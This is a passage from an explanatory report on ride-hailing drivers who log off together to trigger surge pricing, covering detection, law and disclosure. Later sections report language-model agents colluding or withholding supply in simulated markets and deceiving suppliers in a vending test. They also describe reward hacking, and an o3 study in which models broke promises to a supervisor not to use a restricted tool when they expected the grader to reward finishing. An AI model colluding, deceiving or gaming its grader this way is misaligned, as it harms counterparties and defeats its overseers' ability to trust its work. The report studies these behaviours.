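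Real drivers also log off to eat, use the toilet or take a trip on another app. With a 36-minute freeze, a driver who takes four ten-minute breaks in a shift would lose another 104 minutes, worth about $35. Tripathy acknowledges that a long freeze could interfere with drivers' regular activities and recommends the shortest freeze that works. A platform could exempt a few breaks from the freeze, or apply it only when many drivers leave the same lot together. A freeze might also break the 16-hour access rule that New York City adopted in 2025.

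Schröder and colleagues suggest two remedies that restrict nobody. Shared rides mean riders need fewer drivers, and better public transport gives riders another choice when the fare rises. Both make it more likely that a driver who logs off will lose the customer. A late train from the airport might therefore reduce withholding, though the city would have to pay for it.

### Warnings, suspensions and mistakes

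Tripathy wrote in 2021 that collusion was hard to detect and continued largely unchecked, despite Uber's and Lyft's threats to close drivers' accounts. A platform that earns more during surges also has less reason to look for collusion, so a regulator shouldn't take a lack of suspensions as evidence that drivers aren't withholding supply.

Stricter enforcement can punish many innocent drivers, even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 10,000 drivers log off and return within ten minutes on one night, and 200 of them are withholding. A detector that catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 180 drivers who were withholding and 196 who weren't.

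If the errors were random, requiring flags on three separate nights would catch about 146 of the 200 and almost never flag an innocent driver. But a driver who prays or eats at the same time every evening may trigger a false alarm each time. The platform should therefore ask for an explanation before it suspends anyone. A warning does little harm to an innocent driver, and a driver who continues after one can less easily claim ignorance. Lyft began with warnings when it acted against station flipping.

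In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its use of software to suspend drivers. The case followed a 2020 complaint that a French human rights group made to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites the European rules on automated decisions and on what companies must tell people about how their data is used.

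The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking needless detours to raise fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch authority also said that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber denied this, and said that the temporary suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent removal for suspected fraud. A platform that automatically suspended drivers for coordinated log-offs would run a similar legal risk, although these were not among the reported grounds in Uber's case.

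### Whether competition law allows drivers to log off together

Uber and Lyft generally treat their drivers as independent contractors, which makes each driver a separate business. Competition law normally forbids separate businesses from agreeing on prices or jointly withholding supply. American law exempts workers' collective action over pay from this ban, but courts disagree about when contractors qualify.

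The most favorable ruling for drivers came from a case about jockeys in Puerto Rico. Thirty-seven jockeys, all independent contractors, demanded better pay and refused to race. A lower court ordered them to stop the boycott and awarded $1,190,685 in damages, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit reversed that decision and held that the exemption can cover contractors if the dispute is about pay for their labor.

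The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, adopted this view in January 2025. Its *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity* promises not to challenge contractors who act together for better pay. The statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or other agencies, and it notes that courts had not yet decided whether the exemption covers organizing by gig workers. The commission approved it three to two, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Says Antitrust Laws Don’t Apply to Gig Economy Collective Bargaining*. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chair later that month. *Parting Shots*, a commentary published by the Federalist Society, argues that the policy contradicts about a century of case law.

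Reagan National is in Virginia, where federal courts follow the Fourth Circuit, not the First. In 1965 the Fourth Circuit refused the exemption to independent horseshoers who had agreed on a price and boycotted stables that used anyone else. The court noted that the horseshoers chose their own hours, owned their tools and set their own prices. Ride-hailing drivers also choose their hours and own their tools, but they don't set their prices. In 1970 another appeals court refused the exemption to truckers who wanted more money for operating their own trucks. That decision could also count against drivers who supply their own cars.

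In 2018 the Ninth Circuit allowed a competition lawsuit to proceed against Seattle over a city law that let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively over pay. The court found that Washington State had not clearly authorized that kind of price-fixing, according to Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018).

A secret log-off is harder to defend than any of these campaigns. The jockeys openly refused to work until their pay improved, whereas the airport drivers made no demand to Uber or Lyft before switching off their apps, then switched them back on two minutes later to collect higher fares from passengers. The drivers could argue that they were unhappy with their pay and that the federal exemption covers "any controversy concerning terms or conditions of employment". But even if a court accepted this argument, the exemption would protect them only from competition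 claims, and Uber could still close their accounts for breaking its rules.

European guidance comes closer to the airport case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) protect self-employed people who negotiate with a platform over working conditions, along with any coordination that the negotiations require. In one example, delivery riders agree among themselves to make no more than 20 deliveries in four hours. The guidelines don't protect that agreement, because it didn't come from negotiations with the platforms, but it isn't automatically illegal, and an authority would have to assess it separately. A coordinated log-off outside any negotiation would probably be treated the same way.

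In July 2023 Catalonia's competition authority fined Élite Taxi, a Barcelona association of self-employed taxi drivers, for a boycott campaign against Uber, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Catalan Competition Authority Fines a Taxi Association for Boycott Conduct*. Catalan News' *Barcelona taxi union fined €123,000 for pressuring drivers* reports that the association had exposed taxi drivers who used Uber's app and told its members how to put pressure on them. Élite Taxi said it would challenge the fine in court. Drivers who pressure others in a waiting lot to log off might face a similar case, but the decision doesn't settle whether drivers who all log off willingly could face one too.

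As of late 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have ruled on drivers who logged off together to raise surge prices. Platforms have a reason not to bring such a case. To accuse its drivers of fixing prices, Uber, for example, would have to argue that they are competing businesses, even though its own algorithm sets their fares. A passenger, Spencer Meyer, had already used that argument against Uber's chief executive in a 2015 lawsuit, *Meyer v. Kalanick*. In Judge Jed Rakoff's summary, Meyer claimed that the executive had conspired with drivers to set fares through Uber's pricing algorithm.

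## Deciding what to disclose when drivers or price-setters use AI

Drivers need to know something about how a platform calculates surges to check whether a payment was correct or plan a shift around the next surge. But if the platform publishes its rule, drivers who want to game it can also work out how many colleagues would have to log off to start a surge.

Keeping a pricing rule secret protects it less than one might expect. The drivers at Reagan National didn't need Uber's formula because they could watch the fare, and others shared their guesses on online forums. Secrecy mostly affects drivers who have nobody to compare notes with. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could change this, because a driver can give one a published rule and ask what to do.

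### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive regulates companies that organize work through apps. Article 9 obliges a platform to explain its automated decisions to workers in plain language, including decisions about pay. It must tell them:

- the main parameters of the decisions
- how much each parameter matters
- how a worker's own behavior affects the decisions

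*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* reviews the law and finds that the platform has to disclose parameters and logic but not formulas. For a surge rule, a notice might tell drivers that their extra pay depends mainly on the numbers of riders and available drivers nearby, and that a driver who logs off no longer counts as available. The part about logging off describes the trick the airport drivers used, and the law seems to require the platform to disclose it.

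Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). In August, the Czech Republic still had only a draft act, with key provisions expected to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany's government was still drafting its law in May (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has narrowed to whether platform workers legally count as employees, leaving less attention for the rules on algorithms.

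A directive normally binds governments, and companies have to follow it only once national law puts it into effect. So a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't yet use Article 9 against Uber.

### Pay that drivers can't check

Until 2023, British Uber drivers could check their own pay, because the fare depended on time and distance and Uber kept 25%. Uber then introduced what it called dynamic pricing, starting in London, and began to set the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately. It removed riders' fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking riders what they had paid.

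Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) recovered the missing figures in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* through data protection law, which lets people in Britain and the EU request the records a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, to gather the records of 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25% after the change, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. Suppose one rider pays £10 and the driver gets all of it, while another rider pays £40 and the driver gets £20. Uber's share averages 25% across the two trips (0% and 50%), but it keeps £20 of the £50, or 40%. In the same way, the amount left for Uber after paying the driver could rise by 38%, from £8.47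 to £11.70 per hour on a trip, while its average percentage stayed the same. At the end of 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week, which can hide this pattern.

Drivers' hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, since demand and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers who volunteered their records may have had more problems with Uber than most. The figures on how Uber split fares are stronger evidence, because they come from the company's own records and describe the new pricing directly.

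The researchers also tested how predictable pay was, using a statistical model with over 60 facts about each trip. Trained on 2021 trips, the model explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. Trained on 2022 trips, it predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. Trained on 2023 trips, it explained 89% of the variation in 2024. After a year, the new rule was therefore fairly predictable for anyone with the pooled records of many drivers, which a single driver doesn't have. A group that wanted to game the rule could pool its records in the same way.

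### Giving the rules to 500 AI drivers

In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, from October 2026, Xinyu Wang and Andres Fielbaum simulated drivers whose AI assistants had read the rules. They studied repositioning, in which a platform pays idle drivers to move to another zone, under two policies:

- The reactive policy counts the requests that each zone has just lost for lack of a driver and sends drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible.
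- The forecast-based policy predicts requests for the next 30 minutes and pays a driver to move only if it expects the extra commission to exceed the payment.

A language model made each driver's decisions and was instructed to maximize that driver's net income. It could accept or refuse passengers and repositioning offers, or move to another zone without pay. In half of the tests, it also received the platform's rules in six plain-language paragraphs, written to match Article 9. The models answered every question correctly when tested on their understanding of the rules.

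The smaller simulation had ten drivers, three zones and two models, Jev and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under both policies and with both models, disclosure raised drivers' income by 3% to 50%, and more passengers got rides. The platform's profit rose in three of the four cases. The exception was the reactive policy with Jev, where profit fell by 15%, compared with a 48% rise with Haiku under the same policy. The difference came from drivers' unpaid moves, which compensated for the policy reacting too late. Profit was highest when each driver made about ten of these moves. Disclosure cut the number per driver from 15 to 11 with Haiku, which was close to the best number, and from nine to five with Jev, which was too few.

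The larger simulation covered one Wednesday in Manhattan, with 500 drivers run by Jev and about 52,000 ride requests from New York taxi records.

| Effect of disclosure in Manhattan | Reactive policy | Forecast-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repositioning offers refused | From 78% to 25% | From 81% to 27% |
| Repositioning payments per day | +$3,430 | +$620 |
| Platform's commission per day | −$1,990 | +$950 |
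| Platform's profit | −3.7% | +0.2% |
| Each driver's income per day | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

Before disclosure, drivers under the reactive policy refused most offers, but many then drove on their own to places where the platform wanted drivers. The platform got about 930 such trips a day for free. Once drivers knew the rules, they accepted the offers and the platform had to pay. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening rush but had few riders left by the time the drivers arrived.

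The forecast-based policy made fewer and cheaper offers, and only where the forecast predicted they would cover their cost, so the platform lost nothing when drivers accepted more of them. Even under the reactive policy, the platform earned 4.5% more with informed AI drivers than with drivers who obeyed every instruction.

Wang and Fielbaum also mixed 100 or 250 AI drivers with drivers who always obeyed. Under the reactive policy, the AI drivers gained mostly at the expense of the obedient drivers. Under the forecast-based policy, both groups earned more than in a fully obedient fleet. But in one test with 250 AI drivers, disclosure lowered the platform's profit by 0.6% and the obedient drivers' income by about $7 a day. A published rule may also help some AI users more than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded goods on behalf of the company's staff, and Wang and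 Fielbaum note that the stronger models systematically did better.

These results don't show that a surge rule is safe to publish. Drivers in the simulation couldn't log off, remember anything beyond their recent history, or message each other. Riders accepted any fare. The ten-driver version did allow one kind of withholding: a driver who refused a passenger no longer counted as available, which could raise the next fare. The disclosed rules included this, yet the AI drivers almost never refused a passenger. This is weak evidence of restraint, since a refusal also sent the driver to the back of the queue.

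The AI drivers had more information than Article 9 would give real ones. With or without disclosure, they saw how many requests and idle drivers were in each zone. The Manhattan rules also included the exact formula for repositioning pay, which was the distance times a quarter of the destination's rate per kilometer.

### AI agents that hold back supply

In other recent experiments, AI agents did withhold supply. Several used a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is $120 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them.

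| Units sold by each firm | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $40 | $1,600 |
| 30 | $60 | $1,800 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm sells 40. Both firms earn more if each sells only 30, but either could then cheat by selling 45 and make $2,025. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to curb collusion between language models, uses this kind of market because researchers can calculate what firms would sell without colluding.

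In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, kept prices above the Nash level. The largest firms cut their output, while the smallest sold more and profited from the high price, much like a driver who stays online while the others log off. All the firms earned at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers conclude that the collusion was intentional, because the market would have come within 1% of the equilibrium in six rounds if every firm had chosen its most profitable output each round. The equilibrium was therefore easy to reach, but a model that cautiously repeated whatever had worked before could also have missed it without intending to collude.

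Competition had a stronger effect in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026), which simulates a small electricity market with ten kilowatt-hours of battery storage. When one agent controlled all the storage, it charged the batteries to a peak of 1.9 kilowatt-hours. The peak rose to 3.1 with two agents and 4.1 with three, at which point the results no longer differed measurably from those of agents that ignored their effect on the price. The single agent gained 8 cents a day by withholding storage, while two other market participants lost 82 cents between them, mostly by buying extra power from the grid. Looking only at the withholding agent's profit can therefore miss a much larger loss to others.

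Language-model sellers can also push up prices without reducing supply. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), every buyer and seller in a simulated local electricity market used a language model. The sellers saw past prices and kept raising their asking prices, since a buyer who found no seller had to pay the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sellers' gains rose throughout the simulation, while buyers' gains fell.

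Results also vary between models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has language models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 5 proposed setting price floors and dividing products between rivals, but it broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three newer models colluded, although all deceived suppliers.

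Drivers using AI might not need to collude to trigger a surge price. If 100 drivers use the same model with the same pricing rule, it may advise them all to log off at the same moment. Wang and Fielbaum looked for such herding in Manhattan. At 8 p.m. under the reactive policy, the share of idle drivers in a zone who made the same move was about 9 percentage points above chance without disclosure and 19 points above with it. Part of the increase came from drivers moving more often.

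### Buyers who refuse a fair price

When a program learns prices from people's past choices, buyers can lower later prices by refusing a price they would be happy to pay. Suppose a buyer wants one item on each of two days, and each item is worth $10 to them. The seller charges $8 on the first day, and charges $8 again if the buyer accepts. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that $8 was too high and charges $4 on the second day.

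| First day | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $8 | $2 + $2 = $4 | $16 |
| Refuse $8 | $0 + $6 = $6 | $4 |

The buyer does better by refusing, though an impatient buyer might still accept. Refusing gives up $2 today to gain an extra $4 tomorrow, which is worthwhile only if the buyer values a dollar tomorrow at more than 50 cents today.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyzes this problem for online advertising, where the same advertisers buy space repeatedly. It measures "strategic regret", the revenue a seller loses compared with selling to a buyer who always answers truthfully. If the buyer cares about future gains as much as present ones, the worst-case loss under any pricing algorithm grows in proportion to the number of sales, so the seller cannot eliminate it by learning from more sales.

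If the buyer is impatient, the seller can start with a high price, lower it in small steps until the buyer accepts, and then never raise it. Because the steps are small, the buyer gains little by refusing, and accepting never leads to a higher price later. For a buyer whose valuation stays the same, the seller's total loss grows with the square root of the number of sales, so with 100 times as many sales, the loss per sale is about a tenth as large.

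Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) reduced the loss further by repeating a refused price several times before lowering it. In the example, suppose the buyer returns every day indefinitely and values each day's gain at 80% of the previous day's. If the seller holds the price at $8 for five days before cutting it to $4, refusing is no longer worthwhile. But a buyer who really can't pay more than $7 also has to wait five days, just as limiting how fast surge prices can rise makes riders wait in a real shortage. Drutsa (2017) later reduced the loss's growth rate to the theoretical minimum.

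Another remedy is to limit how much any one person's answers can change the price. Liu, Huang and Wang (2018) show that this keeps the loss small when each buyer takes part in only a small fraction of the sales. A price learned from thousands of riders is therefore much harder to manipulate than one learned from a single rider's history.

The same reasoning applies to a driver who refuses low pay in the hope of a better offer, so an auditor should check whether a platform adjusts offers to each driver's past refusals. Drivers may also fear that refusing will count against them. One told Binns and colleagues that after turning down two jobs, drivers wonder whether the system is ignoring them and feel they had better accept the next. Telling drivers that refusals don't count against them would remove this pressure, but it would also make refusing safer for those who want to push up pay.

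### The shopkeeper that gave discounts

A language model that sets prices can also respond to what customers tell it. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that customers talked an AI model that set prices into giving them numerous discount codes, and that others used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, the model said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suggested that the model's training to be helpful had made it too willing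 to agree. Its prices were easy to manipulate through persuasion because sending a message took almost no effort and a single customer could change the price.

A follow-up that December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as the shop's manager. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made the shopkeeper research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

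The fall in discounts probably overstates the improvement, because employees had also tired of asking for them. They moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price, and Wall Street Journal reporters later found their own ways to get free items. Andon Labs' newer simulations have tested how models deal with suppliers and rivals, which is a different skill from resisting customers. A simpler protection would be to let the model talk to customers while ordinary software refuses any sale below cost, including through a refund or store credit.

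### What a platform can safely publish

Drivers need different information to check their pay than a group needs to create a surge.

| Information | What drivers can do with it | What a group could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | Understand why pay changes | Learn which signal to move |
| Rider's fare and driver's pay for each finished trip | Check the platform's share | Very little, unless many drivers pool their records |
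| Formula | Recalculate a payment | Calculate whether withholding pays |
| Live count of drivers | Avoid crowded areas | See whether enough drivers have logged off |
| Exact threshold | Predict when a surge will start | Hide just enough drivers to start it |

A platform should publish the parameters, since Article 9 requires it and most drivers can guess them anyway. It should also show the rider's fare and the driver's pay after every trip, when the price can no longer change. These figures would have revealed the pattern that Binns and colleagues needed 258 data requests to find.

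Whether to publish the pricing formula depends on whether drivers can game it. If accepting every trip is already a driver's best choice, publishing the formula gives drivers a reason to believe that. If a group of drivers could profit by logging off together, publishing it would spare them some of the experimenting needed to find out how. In that case, an independent auditor could check the formula, and drivers could receive the numbers behind each payment a week later. They could then recalculate their pay, but the numbers would arrive too late to help them plan a log-off that same evening.

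Disclosing live data needs more care. Drivers have to see the current surge to know where riders need them, but a group that logs off together to raise the surge can also use it to decide when to come back. Drivers don't need an exact count of how many are online. With that count, the group could check whether everyone had logged off and more easily catch members who stayed online.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only a little. In the earlier example, a group of 80 drivers that knows the threshold keeps 40 online and collects $1,000 an hour instead of $719. If the group doesn't know the threshold and keeps 50 online, there is no surge and it collects only about $637. If it cautiously keeps just 30 online, it still collects $894. Secrecy reduces a cautious group's gain by a little more than a third, and only until the group finds the threshold by trial and error.

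Before publishing a rule, a platform could test it on AI drivers that can log off, remember earlier evenings and message each other. The Manhattan simulation cost about 23 cents per 1,000 decisions, so the test would be cheap. If the AI drivers find a profitable way to withhold supply, the platform should change the rule, because keeping the rule secret won't stop human drivers from finding the same strategy.

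## Comparing gamed prices with other failures of proxy measures

A surge price should depend on how many drivers could take a passenger now. No platform can measure that directly, so the rule uses the number of drivers shown online as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. That number can be too high, because Uber and Lyft both count a driver who is waiting on both apps but can serve only one rider. It can also be too low, as it was each time the drivers at Reagan National switched off their apps.

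The pricing formula can be right even when this count is wrong. In the first section's example, the count falls from 100 drivers to 40 and the surge rises to $12. That is what the designer intended if the other 60 have gone home, but the surge should be zero if they are sitting in the lot with their apps off. Testing the formula on real shortages wouldn't reveal this problem. Adjusting it wouldn't help either, because any formula that uses only the counts of riders and drivers must set the same surge for real and faked shortages.

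Schools, lenders and AI developers also rely on proxies that can fail. Researchers have described these failures formally, and some of the remedies also work for prices.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

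Regressional Goodhart comes from random error, because picking the highest readings also picks out the largest errors. Suppose a platform pays a bonus in whichever of 50 zones appears to have the largest driver shortage. If the real differences between zones and the counting errors are equally large, and both follow a bell curve, a zone that looks 12 drivers short is on average six short.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when conditions move outside the range in which the proxy worked. For example, the number of drivers online is normally a good guide to how many trips they can complete, but long pickups make it unreliable in the "wild goose chase" described in the first section.

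In causal Goodhart, the designer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A platform that wanted to raise its count of logged-in drivers could automatically keep drivers logged in after their shifts. The count would rise, but the number of drivers willing to take a trip would not.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals breaks the link between a proxy measure and its target. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen through any of the other three mechanisms, so the categories overlap.

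### Where an induced shortage belongs

An induced shortage is an adversarial failure of a proxy measure, in this case the count of available drivers. Random error can't explain it, because the errors of many independent drivers largely cancel out. If each of 100 drivers is on a break 8% of the time, the count usually stays within about three of 92, whereas a coordinated log-off removes all 100 from the count at once. Extreme conditions can't explain it either, since the drivers in the simulated airport lot raised the fare on ordinary evenings with about 100 cars waiting. The mechanism is causal, because logging off changes the count without changing how many drivers are there, but the failure is adversarial because the drivers make that change rather than the platform.

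Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind further by where the motive comes from. In "adversarial misalignment", the other party already has its own goal, as a rival company would if it sent false requests to push up Uber's fares. In a "cobra effect", the designer's incentive creates the motive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. Withholding is a cobra effect because drivers would have no reason to log off for two minutes if a shortage didn't raise their pay. But the breeders produced real snakes, while the airport drivers changed only the count of available drivers. The Citi Bike riders who emptied a station and were then paid to refill it are closer to the original story.

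Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes input spoofing, in which an opponent supplies false evidence, from input filtering, in which the opponent hides true evidence. A false ride request is spoofing, and a driver who logs off to withhold supply is filtering. The distinction matters for prevention because a platform can check a claim, for example by asking for a deposit with each request, but a driver who logs off makes no claim to check. Verifying every driver's identity and location would keep fake drivers out of the count but would not stop real drivers from logging off.

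Withholding also makes a very large measured shortage weaker evidence of a real one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, relying on the measure does little harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the highest readings, a higher reading goes with a lower value of the goal. Ordinary breaks cause small errors in the count of drivers, but a coordinated log-off causes a very large one. At an airport where all 100 drivers are almost never busy at once, a count of zero is better evidence of a log-off than of a shortage, yet it triggers the largest surge.

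### Strategic classification

Studies have found that children whose parents own many books do better at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that a school couldn't use this fact to choose students for long, because parents would fill their attics with unread books. They describe the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A player called Contestant then alters some features, at a cost, before Jury applies the rule. The payoffs are

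Jury's payoff = probability that the decision on the altered features is correct for the original ones

Contestant's payoff = outcome − cost of the alteration

The outcome is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a rejected Contestant alters features only if doing so costs less than 2.

A weekly bonus works the same way. Suppose a platform pays $100 to every driver who completes 20 trips, and a driver can fake a trip with a friend for $20 in fees and time. Faking four trips costs $80 and is worthwhile, but faking five costs the whole bonus, so any driver with at least 16 real trips will collect it. If the platform raises the requirement to 24 trips, only drivers with at least 20 real trips gain by reaching it. The bonus now goes to the right people, but a driver with exactly 20 real trips has to spend $80 on fake ones to get the $100.

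Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the cost of an alteration is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones, as with books. They tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was rough. With arbitrary costs, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is hard in general. Both results describe worst cases, so a designer with one signal and a few dozen drivers can still do the calculation directly.

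In this model, each person's result depends only on their own features. That describes both the bonus and the Rumford paper mill well, since the mill's payments depended on its own baseline. It doesn't describe an airport lot, where one driver logging off changes the fare for everyone and the drivers who stay online gain the most.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

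Their model represents a predictor by its settings, θ, and the data that appear after someone puts it to use by D(θ). Two definitions follow:

- A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing.
- It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error after being put to use.

In one of the paper's examples, a prediction pushes the chance of an event in the predicted direction. With suitable numbers, the stable predictor gives a 75% chance, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal predictor exaggerates, giving 83% for an event that then happens 77% of the time, but its average error is lower because events are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call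 this "steering", as opposed to learning how people already behave. They liken a firm that has this power to a price maker in economics, and a firm that lacks it to a price taker. The drivers in the airport lot steer the platform as a group, though each driver alone is close to a price taker.

A surge forecast can make itself wrong, as a traffic forecast can. Suppose a train station will be 30 drivers short without a surge. The platform sets the surge in proportion to the forecast shortage, and the surge attracts one driver from elsewhere for every two in the forecast. If the forecast is 30, the surge attracts 15 drivers, so the actual shortage is 15. If the platform then forecasts 15 for the next evening, the surge attracts only 7.5 drivers and the shortage is 22.5. If it keeps using each evening's shortage as the next forecast, the forecasts settle at 20, where they match the actual shortage.

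If drivers respond twice as strongly, the forecasts alternate between 30 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the prediction. In this example, that means fewer than one driver responds for each driver forecast to be missing. If the response is stronger, the predictions can diverge. Manheim describes two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

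Competition also affects the forecasts. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ride-hailing platforms that forecast demand or driver supply to set prices. Since riders and drivers use several apps, the demand and supply on one platform also depend on its rivals' prices.

Alternating forecasts look like the price cycles described earlier, but nobody has to plan them, because each driver in the station example just goes where the pay is better. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same predictor always produces the same data, which isn't true of a price cycle. At a price of 0.6 in the worked cycle, every driver is offline if the price is rising and online if it is falling. A platform that estimated from its records how many drivers come at 0.6 would get an average that is never correct. Later research, which Narang and colleagues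 review, allows for conditions that also change over time. Such a model would have to include how many drivers are waiting offline, which the platform doesn't know.

### Reward hacking

AI developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model tries different responses, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Manheim mentions a program that returned an empty list when asked for a sorted one, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

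Pricing programs can also improve a measure while serving riders worse. Suppose a platform trains one to reduce the average wait of riders who get a car. At the normal fare, 100 riders get cars and wait six minutes on average. At triple the fare, only ten do, and they wait two minutes. The program would learn to charge triple. The average is accurate, but the platform chose the wrong measure, because it leaves out the 90 riders who no longer get cars.

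*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimized too heavily against an imperfect grader. It left out adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the grader, because its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". It warned that its results might not hold once models were powerful enough.

More recent evidence suggests that some models do take the grader into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior, so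 observing its behavior isn't enough to identify it.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished by any means. Both copies then received a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish without it.

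| How often the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar upward trend on coding-style tests, though its strength varied by test. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader much more closely after Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained it to cheat. On one coding-style measure, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points. These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. They don't show how the finished o3 behaves, because the o3 versions tested had no safety training.

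The experiment resembles the test for gaming in the first section, which is whether a driver would still log off if the price didn't depend on how many drivers were online. Both change the reward and keep the task the same. A driver who stays online to serve riders looks the same in the platform's records as one who is waiting for a chance to create a surge, just as an honest model looks the same in ordinary tests as one that expects a reward for honesty.

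### What is different about prices

| | Induced shortage | Strategic classification | Performative prediction | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
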